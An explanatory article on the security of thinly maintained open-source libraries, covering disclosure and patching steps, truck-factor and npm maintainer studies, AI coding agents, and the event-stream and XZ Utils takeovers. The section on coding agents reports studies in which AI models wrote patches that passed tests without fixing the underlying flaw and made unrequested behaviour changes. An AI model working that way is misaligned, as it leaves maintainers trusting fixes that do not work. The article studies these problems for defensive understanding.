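# AI coding agents and the security of thinly maintained open-source libraries

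## How open-source libraries are maintained and how they fail

An open-source library is reusable code that anyone may read, copy and build into their own programs. Libraries do work that most programs need, such as reading a file format, compressing data or opening a network connection. The libraries a program builds on are its dependencies, and these usually have dependencies of their own, so a developer who picks a handful of libraries can end up with a great many. Ladisa, Plate and colleagues (2022) note in *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* that download tools fetch dozens or hundreds of libraries for a single project.

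Each library has one or more maintainers, the people with the right to accept changes to it and publish its releases. Large projects have teams of maintainers, but many widely used libraries are thinly maintained, meaning that they depend on one or a few people, often unpaid, for review, fixes and releases. AI systems can now find flaws in these libraries and write patches for them, but can also send their maintainers more reports and code than they have time to read. The effect on users' safety depends on how code gets from a maintainer to the people who run it.

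### From repository to user

A library's source code is kept in a repository, which stores the code and the history of every change, usually on a hosting site such as GitHub. Anyone can read a public repository, but only maintainers can change it. An outsider who wants to change something submits a pull request, a proposed code change that a maintainer reviews and then accepts, declines, or sends back for corrections. The maintainer need not know who the outsider is. Ladisa and colleagues describe a custom in which even an anonymous account earns trust through a run of good contributions, and the existing maintainers may then promote its owner to maintainer.

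Most users install a library as a package and never touch its repository, so an accepted change doesn't reach many people until it is packaged and published. An automated build system takes the source code, fetches whatever it depends on, usually runs the project's tests and packs up the result. A maintainer then gives the package a version number and publishes it to a package registry, a public service from which programs download libraries automatically, such as npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python or RubyGems for Ruby. The *Terminology* of SLSA, a security framework for this whole chain, describes publishing as pointing an unchanging package name at a new file. Whoever can publish under a library's name therefore decides what its users receive.

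After a maintainer releases a new version of a library, downstream developers, whose programs use the library, have to adopt it themselves. Some have tools that update it automatically, while others pin the version number and change it by hand, which they sometimes forget to do. If their program uses the library through a second library, they may also have to wait for that library's maintainers to update.

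### Accidental flaws and planted code

A library can harm its users through accidental flaws or planted code. An accidental flaw is faulty code that a contributor wrote in good faith and a reviewer missed. It may remain in the library for years before an attacker learns how to exploit it. Planted code is code that someone added on purpose to harm users, including backdoors that let an attacker in. Nobody has to discover it before it can cause harm, which can happen when the program runs or as soon as a developer installs the package.

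A company that installs every new version within the hour therefore closes accidental flaws quickly, but it takes in planted code just as quickly. Planted and accidental flaws can also look alike. Ladisa and colleagues count removing a permission check or bringing back an old flaw as a malicious change, but a reviewer who catches either may have no way to tell it from carelessness.

An attacker can plant code without involving a maintainer by publishing a new package under a name that resembles a popular one and waiting for people to mistype. There are three ways to get harmful code into a library that people already use. First, the attacker can submit a harmful change that passes review. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020), a survey of such attacks, notes that a legitimate maintainer still has to approve the pull request, so this route depends on one person's attention. Second, the attacker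 can become a maintainer by winning the trust of the people in charge, which is how a backdoor got into the compression library XZ Utils. Third, the attacker can steal access, such as a maintainer's password, and publish directly to the registry, where the harmful version need not match anything in the public repository. SLSA's *Supply chain threats* gives the example of Codecov, a code-testing service. An attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the place from which Codecov's users downloaded the real one. The second and third routes are both takeovers, in which the attacker gains the power to publish the project's code.

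When Ladisa and colleagues asked 17 specialists to rate 33 safeguards, the specialists rated review of proposed changes the most useful, at 4.6 on a five-point scale. Stopping harmful code before it enters the source is valuable because from there it reaches users however they obtain the library. But review depends on human attention, and a thinly maintained library has little of it. In another incident, a contractor slipped a malicious change into the cryptocurrency project SushiSwap. Review by two people could have caught it, according to SLSA, but a library with one maintainer has no second person to review changes.

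### One flaw, six steps

Most of the later developments covered here concern accidental flaws and the work of removing them. A hypothetical case shows who has to do that work. Suppose one person spends evenings maintaining a small library that reads subtitle files. A video player uses the library directly. A streaming company uses it indirectly, through a media toolkit on its servers, and hardly anyone there knows. Each entry in a subtitle file begins with a number that gives the entry's length, but the library never checks that number against the text that follows. A file with a wrong number makes the program read memory it should not touch, and the program may crash or expose whatever data was there.

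The finder of a mistake could be a user whose media player crashed, a security researcher, or a machine doing fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs to make it crash. Finding mistakes used to take rare skill or a lot of patience. In April 2026, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts the server software Kubernetes and many related projects, reported in *The AI driven shift in vulnerability discovery* that people with no expertise could find real vulnerabilities with minimal effort, and could as easily produce convincing reports of vulnerabilities that do not exist. Finding a vulnerability may now take an afternoon and some computing time.

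People who find a security flaw usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which they report it privately to the maintainer and publish only after a fix or an agreed deadline. Announcing the flaw publicly at the start would alert attackers at the same time as the maintainer. GitHub's *What to do when you receive a vulnerability report* compares this to telling a household, but not the whole street, that its front-door lock is faulty. The *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects*, from the industry body Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), lists several deadlines: at most 14 days on a mailing list for Linux distributors, 45 days at the coordination centre CERT/CC, and 90 days at Google. Finders insist on a deadline because many suppliers have left their users exposed when there was none. Secrecy also carries a risk, since an attacker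 may find the same flaw during this period while users know nothing about it.

The maintainer has to triage the report, which means deciding whether the flaw is real, whether it is a security problem, and how urgent it is. This requires reproducing the crash and working out whether an attacker could cause it in a real program. Many reports fail at this point. CNCF mentions flaws that only someone with full control of the machine could use, which would gain that person nothing. It also mentions demonstrations that attack code copied out of a project instead of the project itself. A copied subtitle reader, for example, might crash on a file that the real library would have rejected before the reader ran.

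*Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026) estimates that checking a report takes one to eight hours, while CNCF estimates hours to days. On the lower estimate, ten reports take 10 to 80 hours. A maintainer who can spare five hours a week would need two to sixteen weeks to learn which of the ten are real, and sixteen weeks is longer than Google's 90-day disclosure deadline, even before work on a fix begins. Others can check the reports if someone pays them. In a pilot described in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026), GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

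The obvious fix, which takes ten minutes to write, is to reject any entry whose stated length runs past the end of the file. But this may fix only part of the flaw if a second function, for entries that span several lines, relies on the same length. It may also reject thousands of harmless files if an old subtitle editor always wrote the length one too high. Most of the work is knowing such details, and often only the maintainer knows them. Secrecy does not help, because, as OpenSSF warns, a fix that few people see before release may fail to solve the problem or may break something else.

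On a well-staffed project, a colleague would review the patch, but the subtitle library's maintainer can only reread their own work. If the finder supplied the patch, as Aniszczyk and colleagues urge finders to do, the maintainer saves hours of writing but must judge a stranger's code against a deadline, in a part of the library where a mistake does real damage. The patch could also be malicious, and OpenSSF asks maintainers to check every contributed fix for deliberate harm as well as accidental flaws.

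To release the fix, the maintainer publishes a new version and an advisory that tells users which older versions have the flaw. The maintainer will usually also request a CVE, a public identifier for a known security flaw. Security staff use the CVE record to make sure they are all discussing the same problem (OpenSSF, *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)*). GitHub says the number can take one to three days to arrive. Older versions still in use may need the same fix, which is easy to neglect. Roi Nisimi, the researcher featured in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), looks for security fixes that are in a project's main code but missing from a released version. People who install such a version get the flaw even though the maintainer has already fixed it in the main code.

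Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the new version with the old one to find the flaw. OpenSSF estimates that withholding the details therefore delays them by a few days at most. That delay seems to be getting shorter. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into working attacks, so projects need to patch and release faster.

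Releasing the fix does not yet protect anyone. The video player's developers receive an automatic alert, adopt the new version and ship an update, which their own users then have to install. The streaming company waits for the media toolkit to adopt the new version, tests the result and schedules the change. Aniszczyk and colleagues doubt that downstream users can keep up even if AI tools patch every flaw as it comes in, because "business and organizations aren't fast enough to update".

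A library can release fixes only as fast as the slowest step in its process allows. Suppose finders report eight real flaws a month to the subtitle library and its maintainer can get fixes for two of them released, so the backlog grows by six a month. If better tools double the reports to sixteen, the maintainer still releases two fixes and the backlog grows by fourteen flaws a month, all of which an attacker with the same tools could find. CNCF saw this happening in April 2026. Many projects were held up at triage, while Kubernetes, which has more developed procedures, was beginning to be held up at the fixes. CNCF expected the bottleneck to move to each later step in turn.

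Finding flaws faster is still useful if someone can act on the reports, because the flaws already exist and it is better for a defender to find them before an attacker does. A report with a working demonstration, a tested patch and a clear explanation of the danger saves hours in the later steps, while a list of suspicions without supporting evidence adds hours of work.

### What a coding agent can do

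A coding agent is an AI system that reads, writes and runs code over many steps with little human direction. It combines a language model, the kind of program that produces a chatbot's answers, with software that carries out the model's commands and returns the results to it. The agent can open a file, edit it, run the tests, read the error message and edit again. A chatbot that only answers questions can suggest that the subtitle library mishandles false lengths, but an agent can also build the library and test it on a file that contains one.

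By late 2026 agents can do part of each of the six steps. They search code for flaws and write demonstrations to confirm them. They can compare a new report with earlier ones and discard duplicates, which matters now that many people run the same tools on the same code. They draft fixes and tests, and comment on pull requests. They can also prepare a release, or move a downstream program to a new version and check that it still works.

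Agents find, check and patch vulnerabilities unevenly. OpenSSF (2026) advises developers to have agents search for flaws and check them in separate steps, because an agent that attempts both at once often dismisses real vulnerabilities. It also advises repeating the search, since a single run will probably miss flaws that later runs find. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested two leading models of mid-2026 on repairing six difficult, high-impact vulnerabilities. The models often closed only some of the ways to reach a flaw, or added code that passed the tests without fixing the cause. Some patches also made small, unrequested changes to the program's behaviour. The same two mistakes threatened the subtitle fix, and avoiding them took the maintainer's own knowledge of the library. Because the six vulnerabilities were difficult,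 the results are weaker evidence about routine repairs.

AI models also have trouble judging which flaws are urgent. Aniszczyk and colleagues find that models overstate severity, and attribute this to not knowing how a given organisation runs the software, which human outsiders don't know either. Using agents also raises the question of who is responsible for the result. A maintainer could let an agent accept changes and publish releases unaided, but that would remove the review that keeps bad patches from reaching every user. Most of the help on offer keeps that review in place and gives the maintainer more to check. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a similar warning, written for the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, that coding tools add to maintainers' review work while many projects lack reliable funding.

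### Cheaper defence or cheaper attack

Attackers can use agents too, and they have fewer steps to complete. Someone who wants to exploit the subtitle flaw must find it and write the attack, but doesn't have to get a fix reviewed, released and installed. Ladisa and colleagues also observe that an attacker needs only a single weakness, while defenders have to cover everything. Defenders, however, have an advantage of scale, because one fix protects everybody who installs it, and a test kept in the project helps prevent the same mistake from returning. It is therefore not obvious in advance whether AI reduces the work of defence or of attack more for projects with almost no spare human attention. A company that makes a web browser can hire people to read reports, but the owner of the subtitle library still has only five hours a week.

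The number of flaws found doesn't show whether AI coding agents help defenders or attackers more, because a flaw that is easy for defenders to find is usually easy for attackers to find too. The evidence would point to defenders if small projects, as well as famous ones, released fixes sooner after a report and with less of the maintainer's time per real flaw, and if users installed those fixes before attacks began. It would also point to defenders if human or AI reviewers reliably stopped planted code before release. It would point to attackers if queues of confirmed but unfixed flaws kept growing, if attacks began after each release before users could update, or if takeovers required less effort and reached more libraries. Queue length can mislead, because a maintainer who stops accepting outside reports will have a shorter queue but just as many flaws.

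## 2014 to 2026: counting the people behind critical code

In April 2014 security researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the library that about two-thirds of web servers used to encrypt their connections. OpenSSL contained the same mistake as the hypothetical subtitle library: it never checked a length that the sender of a message had stated. A server could therefore send data from its memory, such as passwords, to someone with no right to see it.

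MIT Technology Review's *Where's the Next Heartbleed Bug Lurking?* counted only 11 OpenSSL developers, who donated much of their time. The OpenSSL Software Foundation, which handled the team's contracts, employed one full-time developer and had received $2,000 in donations the year before. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) says that a single developer maintained OpenSSL until 2014, which probably mistakes the one employee for the whole team. Even for a famous project, the number of maintainers depends on whether one counts employees, volunteers or both.

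ACM Queue calculated that $2,000 a year buys about 20 hours of a good programmer's attention, for OpenSSL's more than half a million lines of code. OpenSSL also had unpaid volunteers and income from its foundation's consulting, though the foundation never took in more than $1 million in a year. But consulting clients pay for what they need themselves. Steve Marquess, the foundation's fundraiser, wanted at least six full-time developers who could maintain the code without chasing commercial work. He told Communications of the ACM that making code visible doesn't help if nobody has the time or motivation to look at it. Money arrived after Heartbleed, and OpenSSL (2023) described a commercial company that sold support and paid consultants to work on the library.

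The second shock came in December 2021 with Log4j, a library that Java programs use to log what they do. A flaw that had been in it since 2013 let attackers take control of a program through the text it logged. Many companies did not know they had Log4j, because it had come in through another dependency. The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts Log4j, describes it as dull but necessary software that gives no company an edge over its competitors. Companies that need such software can share the work, and Apache says they generally do so by contributing senior engineers. But the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *CSRB Log4J Key Findings and Recommendations Summary* pointed to the risks of a "thinly-resourced, volunteer-led" open-source community.

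### Computing a truck factor

Two disasters can't show how common thin maintenance is, so researchers needed a measure they could compute for thousands of projects. Many chose the truck factor, the smallest number of people whose departure would leave a project without anyone who knows most of its code. The name comes from asking how many developers a truck would have to hit before the project was in serious trouble.

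Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, compute it from a project's recorded history of changes. They discard documentation and code copied from elsewhere, and merge the different names and email addresses that one developer may have used. Then they score every developer's authorship of every file:

authorship = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

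FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise. DL is the number of changes the developer has made to it, and AC is the number everyone else has made. Creating a file therefore counts for about as much as seven later changes, and other people's changes slowly lower a developer's score. A developer counts as an author of the file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score for that file.

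In a toy project of ten files, Ana is an author of files 1 to 6, Ben of files 7 and 8, and Carla of files 9 and 10. File 6 is the only one that two of them have worked on. Ana created it and has changed it ten times, and Ben has changed it nine times. Ana's score for the file is 3.293 + 1.098 + 1.640 − 0.321 × ln 10, or 5.29. Ben's is 3.293 + 1.476 − 0.321 × ln 11, or 4.00. That is 76% of Ana's score, so Ben is also an author of file 6.

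The method removes the developer who is an author of the most files, then counts how many files still have an author. It repeats this until fewer than half do.

| Developers removed | Files that still have an author | Share of files |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 10 | 100% |
| Ana | 6 to 10 | 50% |
| Ana and Ben | 9 and 10 | 20% |

After Ana leaves, exactly half the files still have an author. The method stops only when fewer than half do, so it removes Ben too, and the truck factor is 2. If Ben had changed file 6 only eight times, he would have 72% of Ana's score and would not count as an author. Only four files would then have an author after Ana left, and the truck factor would be 1. One more edit to one file doubles the truck factor, although Ben knows hardly any more about the project. The difference between a truck factor of 1 and 2 therefore means little for any one project, and the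 measure is better suited to comparing large groups of projects.

Avelino and colleagues applied the method to 133 popular projects on GitHub. The truck factor was 1 in 34% of them and 2 in another 31%. The highest was 57, for the Linux kernel without its drivers. The result can depend heavily on which files are counted. Homebrew, which installs software on Macs, had a truck factor of 250 when the count included the installation recipes that thousands of people had contributed, and 2 when it left them out.

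The researchers also asked the projects' developers whether the results were right. In 84% of the valid answers, developers agreed at least partly that the method had identified the main authors. Only 53% agreed at least partly that losing those people would put the project in trouble. Most of those who disagreed said that somebody else could take over. Others pointed out that the method gives every file equal weight, and that losing the author of a file that never changes may not matter. A developer of the Python toolkit Kivy complained that the method gave more weight to existing code than to current activity, even though a newer team had already taken up the work.

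Coding agents make it harder to count the people who understand a project's code. Someone who submits code that an agent wrote gets credit for it in the project's history, but may not understand it as well as someone who typed it. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) examines how AI-generated code affects measures of who knows the code, including the truck factor. If agents write many of a project's files, its truck factor could rise while fewer people know how the code works.

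### When the main developers leave

A project with a low truck factor may never lose its key developers. In 2019 Avelino and colleagues looked for projects that had. They started with the 500 GitHub projects with the most stars, which users give to projects they like, in each of six programming languages. After removing projects with incomplete or short histories and those that were not really software, they had 1,932. Of these, 57% had a truck factor of 1 and 25% had a truck factor of 2.

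In 315 projects (16%), all the main developers had left at some point. The researchers counted them as having left if none had changed the code for at least a year before the project's most recent change. Of those projects, 128 (41%) recovered because new main developers took over. One new developer was enough in 86% of recoveries, and 64% of recoveries happened within a year. About half of the new main developers had contributed to the project before the previous ones left, but newcomers played a part in 48% of recoveries.

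People mostly revived these projects because they needed them. Of the 33 who answered a survey, 17 said they were using the project themselves. Wide use therefore gives a library some protection, because more people have a reason to step in. But most of the abandoned projects were popular too, and 59% of them did not recover. The most common obstacle respondents faced was lack of time, and five had trouble getting access to the main repository, sometimes because the old maintainers had disappeared. Open-source licences let anyone copy the code and continue under another name, but existing users don't automatically receive the copy's fixes.

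Developers who stop contributing for a year sometimes return. When the researchers tested their one-year rule on developers known to have returned after each gap, it wrongly classed 18% of them as having left. *Myth* (2024) reviews an earlier study of 18 projects, which found that every core developer took at least one break and that 45% stopped contributing completely for a year or more. Those who abandoned a project had a 35% to 55% chance of returning. Some of the 315 losses were probably long absences, though a year's absence is still a problem for a user waiting for a security fix.

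Some of the projects that never recovered may have been finished. Avelino and colleagues read the introductory pages of all 187 and found only one project described as complete, and its maintainers still fixed bugs. This is weak evidence that the others were unfinished, because a maintainer who considers a library finished may never write that down.

### Who can publish on npm

Truck factors count the people who write code, but on npm, the JavaScript registry, writing code does not give someone the right to publish it. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) counts the accounts that have that right. It uses the registry's records up to April 2018 to map 676,539 packages, 199,327 maintainers and the dependencies between packages.

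Their main measure is reach. A package reaches every package that depends on it, directly or indirectly, and a maintainer reaches everything that any of their packages reaches. The average package had 2.8 direct dependencies and about 80 in total, counting indirect ones. Installing an average package therefore meant trusting about 80 other packages and 40 maintainers, most of whom the user had never chosen. The number of maintainers who could each reach more than 10,000 packages rose from 59 in 2015 to 391 by 2018.

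Twenty accounts together reached more than half of the packages on npm. Zimmermann and colleagues found them by repeatedly choosing the account that added the most packages not yet reached. This method does not always find the best combination, so fewer than 20 accounts might be enough. But some accounts do not belong to a single person. One of the largest, which publishes descriptions of other libraries for the TypeScript language, probably belongs to several developers at Microsoft.

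Reach is also an upper limit on what an account could affect, since many programs pin their dependencies and would not take in a harmful release at once. The count gives a forgotten experiment the same weight as a package that runs in a bank. Concentration can also help, because vetting about 140 maintainers could halve the risk from compromised accounts, by the same study's estimate.

*What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (Zahan et al., 2021) uses a June 2021 snapshot of the records of 1.63 million packages. It proposes six signs that a package is an easy target, among them inactivity, overloaded maintainers and maintainer email addresses at expired domains. If the owner of a domain (the part of an email address after the @ sign) stops paying for it, somebody else can register it and receive the maintainer's mail, which endangers the npm account unless it has a second login check.

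An automated search suggested that 5,346 of the maintainers' domains were for sale. The researchers checked 50 of these by hand and found that 33 were not, so they went through the whole list. That left 2,818 maintainers with expired domains, who owned 8,494 packages. Most of these packages were obscure, and an average of 2.4 other packages depended directly on each. The researchers also examined 14,892 popular packages, chosen by downloads and number of dependents. Of these, 33 had a maintainer with an expired domain, and those 33 had an average of 383 direct dependents. The researchers reported their findings to npm's security team.

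Inactivity was far more common. In two years, no one had updated 58.7% of all packages or 38% of the popular ones, which still averaged 76 million downloads a year. For 645 popular packages, no maintainer had updated any npm package in that time. Zahan and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell an abandoned package from a finished one. A few lines of code that pad text to a fixed width may need no changes for a decade. But if somebody reports a flaw in them, someone needs to respond, and the date of the last release is a poor guide to whether anyone will.

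When the researchers surveyed 470 maintainers who owned many packages, more than half agreed that expired domains and unmaintained packages were warning signs. Developers still worry about unmaintained packages. In *Understanding npm Developers' Practices, Challenges, and Recommendations for Secure Package Development* (2026), respondents to an open-ended question about other threats mentioned widely used packages that nobody maintains, because their flaws stay unpatched. They also complained of so many security alerts that the real ones were hard to pick out.

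### The libraries that companies run

GitHub stars and registry records don't show which libraries businesses run. To find out, the Linux Foundation and researchers at Harvard used scan results from firms that check companies' software for known flaws and licence problems. *Census II of Free and Open Source Software* (2022) drew on more than half a million observations of libraries in production software at thousands of companies, and its successor, *Census III* (2024), drew on more than 12 million observations at more than 10,000 companies.

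In Census II, 136 developers wrote more than 80% of the lines added to the 50 most used packages. Census III counted commits, the individual changes recorded in a project's history. In 17% of the most used projects it examined, one developer had made more than 80% of the commits, and in 40% one or two developers had. These results don't show whether concentration rose or fell between the censuses, because one counted lines and the other counted commits.

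The censuses come closer than the GitHub studies to measuring real dependence, but they cover only companies that pay for scans, so they miss a hospital or small firm that has never scanned its software. Both also concentrate on libraries inside applications and may overlook components that come with an operating system. Commit counts can misrepresent how much work a maintainer does. Someone who reviews every proposed change and rejects bad ones but writes little code will have few commits, although the library's safety depends on that work. Automated tools that submit small updates under a maintainer's name can add hundreds of commits.

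### Solo and unpaid maintainers

The newest counts cover more projects but are cruder. In August 2025 Josh Bressers, writing for Open Source Security (2025), used data from ecosyste.ms, which indexes packages from many registries. Of the 11.8 million projects it was tracking, about 7 million had a single maintainer, and another 4 million had an unknown number. Roughly nine in ten of the projects with a known number therefore had one maintainer.

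Most of these projects are small and have few users, so the share of popular packages with one maintainer matters more. Bressers found that about half of the 13,000 most downloaded npm packages had one maintainer, a figure that BMann Consulting's *Open Source is one person* repeats. That is much lower than nine in ten, but it still amounts to some 6,500 heavily used packages. The same people often run several projects. According to a passage from Bressers's article quoted on Hacker News, about 900,000 maintainers look after more than 4 million one-person projects on npm, an average of between four and five each. More recent totals on ecosyste.ms are 12.1 million packages and 1.9 million maintainers.

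A registry's list of maintainers is a reasonable measure of who can publish a package, but a much rougher measure of who works on it. The list can undercount, because a company's whole team may publish through one shared account. It can also overcount, because two of a package's three listed maintainers may have left years ago.

Pay is harder to measure than the number of maintainers, because registries do not record it. Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers to keep their projects to agreed standards, surveyed more than 400 maintainers in 2024, and about 60% were not paid for their work. Maintainers who know Tidelift or want to be paid may have been more likely to reply, so the true share could be higher or lower. In the 2019 study, 13% of the people who rescued abandoned projects gave pay as a reason for contributing. Some developers in that study thought the truck factor mattered less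 when a company backed the project, and one said such a project did not risk being abandoned. That is plausible, but a company can also lose interest. One large project in the study was backed by a non-profit organisation that stopped updating its website and social media accounts around the time the project's main developers left.

### Patching and takeover need different counts

Truck factors and shares of commits are mainly useful for assessing whether a library's flaws can be patched. They indicate how many people know the code well enough to write a correct fix, or to judge one written by a stranger or a coding agent. They are of little use for assessing the risk of takeover, because an attacker who steals a maintainer's password does not need to understand the library, and the stolen account may belong to someone who has not written code for years. Publishing rights, reach and expired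 domains are better measures of that risk, but they do not indicate how quickly anyone could repair an accidental flaw.

A project with a single maintainer has nobody to take over during an illness or to object when a helpful stranger asks for publishing rights. Adding a second person who knows the code makes patching faster, but it also gives attackers another account to steal. For this reason, Zahan and colleagues listed too many maintainers as a warning sign, after finding that the 1% of packages with the most maintainers had 32 each on average. Fewer than 20% of the maintainers they surveyed agreed, and one replied that having many maintainers was fine as long as you knew them. A project can accommodate both views by letting many people review code but only a few publish it, or by requiring two people to approve each release.

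None of these studies measured how many hours maintainers have for review. The closest figure comes from Zahan and colleagues' data on overloaded maintainers, in which the 1% with the greatest reach owned an average of 180 packages each. If one of them had five hours a week, like the owner of the subtitle library, each package would get less than an hour and a half a year. By the lowest estimate of how long it takes to check a security report, that is enough for one report per package, with no time left to fix anything. AI tools have since increased the number of submissions.

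## 2018 to 2024: takeovers won by trust, from event-stream to XZ Utils

A maintainer with too many packages to look after has good reason to welcome an offer of help. In 2018 Dominic Tarr, a developer from New Zealand, owned 422 packages on npm. One was event-stream, a toolkit for programs that process data as it arrives. Tarr no longer used it, but others were downloading it more than two million times a week, according to iTnews' *Unknown dev gets rights to popular module, adds crypto stealer*. A stranger who went by right9ctrl emailed him and offered to maintain it, and Tarr gave them the right to change and publish the code.

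Tarr explained why in his *statement on event-stream compromise* (2018). He had written the package for fun and to learn, and got nothing from maintaining it once it stopped being fun. He compared the job to his promotion from dishwasher to cook, which brought far more responsibility for an extra 50 cents an hour, but maintaining the package brought no extra pay at all. He had shared publishing rights before, as many npm developers did, and right9ctrl looked like "someone who was actually trying to help me". Newcomers often help to revive abandoned projects, as Avelino and colleagues found, so a rule against trusting strangers would leave more projects without a maintainer.

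According to Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018), right9ctrl made harmless updates and added some examples in early September, then released version 3.3.6 on 9 September. This version depended on a small package called flatmap-stream, which was also harmless until 5 October, when a new version introduced malicious code. From then on, people who installed event-stream 3.3.6 received the malicious code automatically.

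The malicious code did nothing on most machines. It targeted Copay, a bitcoin wallet whose developers used event-stream. When they built a new release, the code got into the app and stole the keys of customers who held more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) lists Copay versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 as affected.

The first clue came on 29 October, when a developer asked why nodemon, a popular programming tool that used event-stream, was printing an unexpected warning about outdated encryption, which the malicious code had caused. On 20 November another developer realised that this was probably an attack, and npm removed the harmful versions on 26 November. The code had gone unrecognised for 46 days and stayed available for 52. Tarr could not withdraw it himself because he no longer had publishing rights. Snyk puts the downloads at about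 8 million, but automated build systems download the same package repeatedly, and the code could harm only Copay's customers. Snyk thinks the attack would probably have stayed hidden for a long time without the encryption warning.

### XZ Utils: the helper

The attack on XZ Utils took much longer to prepare and threatened far more people. XZ Utils compresses files, and nearly every Linux system includes it. Lasse Collin had maintained it since 2009, unpaid and mostly alone. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025), which examined the project's records, reports about ten active members in its chat channel and little development under way in 2021.

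On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent XZ Utils a small settings file for text editors. More patches followed. Russ Cox, who reconstructed the campaign in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), considers the early ones harmless even in hindsight. In February 2022, Collin merged the first change that listed Jia Tan as its author.

Two other names appeared on the mailing list. In April 2022 Jigar Kumar began complaining that Jia Tan's patches were making no progress, although Collin had already accepted four of them. In May Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ. Collin apologised for being slow and said that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. In June Kumar wrote that nothing would progress without a new maintainer. Collin answered that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do. He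 added that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens said he was sorry to hear it, but that "the community desires more", and suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. On 29 June Collin replied that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

The complaints were probably coordinated. The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World’s Biggest Backdoor Hack* (2024) found that encryption keys for some of the email accounts were created on the day of the account's first message or a few days before. The people behind these names left no trace elsewhere online. Przymus and Durieux counted eight new users on a list with 29 active users, and six of the eight were active only in this period. However, they found no direct link between the accounts, and the keys don't prove that the accounts were new, because a user can replace an old key.

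Collin also had better reasons than the complaints to trust Jia Tan. The project was visibly more active, with 65 changes in 2022 that thanked a contributor, compared with 16 in a typical earlier year. Jia Tan reviewed other people's code competently and by 30 December 2022, 14 months after the first patch, could add changes without Collin's approval. During 2023 Jia Tan took over releases, announcements, translations and most of the questions from users, and arranged to receive the bug reports from Google's fuzzing service.

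### The backdoor and its discovery

Przymus and Durieux date the first malicious change to 22 January 2024, while Cox dates the planting of the backdoor to 23 February. Jia Tan published two versions of XZ Utils containing the backdoor, 5.6.0 on 24 February and 5.6.1 on 9 March.

The backdoor affected OpenSSH, the program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. Anyone with the attacker's secret key could run any command on an affected server without logging in. OpenSSH does not itself use XZ, but Debian, Ubuntu, Fedora and some other Linux distributions had modified it so that it loaded XZ. An administrator who checked OpenSSH's own list of dependencies would not have found XZ.

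Distributions normally try new versions in test editions first, and the backdoor reached only those. Debian added 5.6.0 to its "unstable" edition on 26 February and to its "testing" edition on 5 March. Fedora shipped the backdoor in Rawhide, its development edition, and in the beta of Fedora 40. From late February, Jia Tan emailed a Fedora developer to ask for the update. On 25 March an account called Hans Jansen asked Debian to adopt 5.6.1, and other unfamiliar accounts supported the request. Jia Tan filed a request with Ubuntu on 28 March. Przymus and Durieux believe that the attacker was aiming for the next stable releases of Red Hat, at the end of April 2024, and Debian, in June. As far as they know, nobody used the backdoor.

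Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the XZ Utils backdoor because logins on a Debian test system were using too much processor time. A refused login that should have taken 0.3 seconds took 0.8. He had also seen strange memory errors involving XZ in the preceding weeks. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, recalls that he first suspected Debian's copy and then realised that the official releases contained the backdoor. He told Debian and other distributors privately on 28 March and published a warning the next day. He did not report the problem to the XZ Utils maintainers, with whom coordinated disclosure would normally start, because one of them appeared to be responsible.

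Debian returned to older code on 28 March, 33 days after the release of 5.6.0. GitHub suspended both maintainers' accounts and restored Collin's on 2 April. Collin then reviewed nearly three years of changes, eight of which proved malicious. He published clean releases on 29 May, according to his page on the backdoor (2024). A long-standing contributor has since become the project's second maintainer.

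The attack might not have lasted even if Freund had not found it. On 29 February a developer working to trim another project's dependencies proposed removing the link through which XZ reached OpenSSH, and the project accepted the change on 5 March. Cox thinks the change would have defeated the attack once distributions adopted it. Some observers suspect that the attacker foresaw this and hurried, which would help to explain the mistakes.

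### Other approaches and an unknown attacker

In April 2024, the OpenSSF and OpenJS foundations warned that the XZ Utils attack "may not be an isolated incident". Their alert, *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering Takeovers*, by Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam, describes a series of emails to OpenJS, which hosts JavaScript projects. The senders used different names but overlapping GitHub-associated email addresses. They urged OpenJS to update one of its popular projects to fix unspecified critical vulnerabilities, and asked to be made maintainers despite little previous involvement. OpenJS gave none of them access. It noticed a similar pattern in two popular projects that it did not host, and alerted their leaders and the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

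These approaches were much cruder than the one to Collin, since nobody had first spent a year doing useful work. Nobody planted any code either, so the senders' intentions can only be inferred. An impatient user might send one such email, but is unlikely to send a series under several names. The emails also went to a council with security policies, whereas Collin had to answer his critics alone. Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam advise maintainers to be wary of false urgency, endorsements from unknown accounts, and exchanges that leave them feeling inadequate. The last warning is unusual in a security notice, but it fits the emails Collin received.

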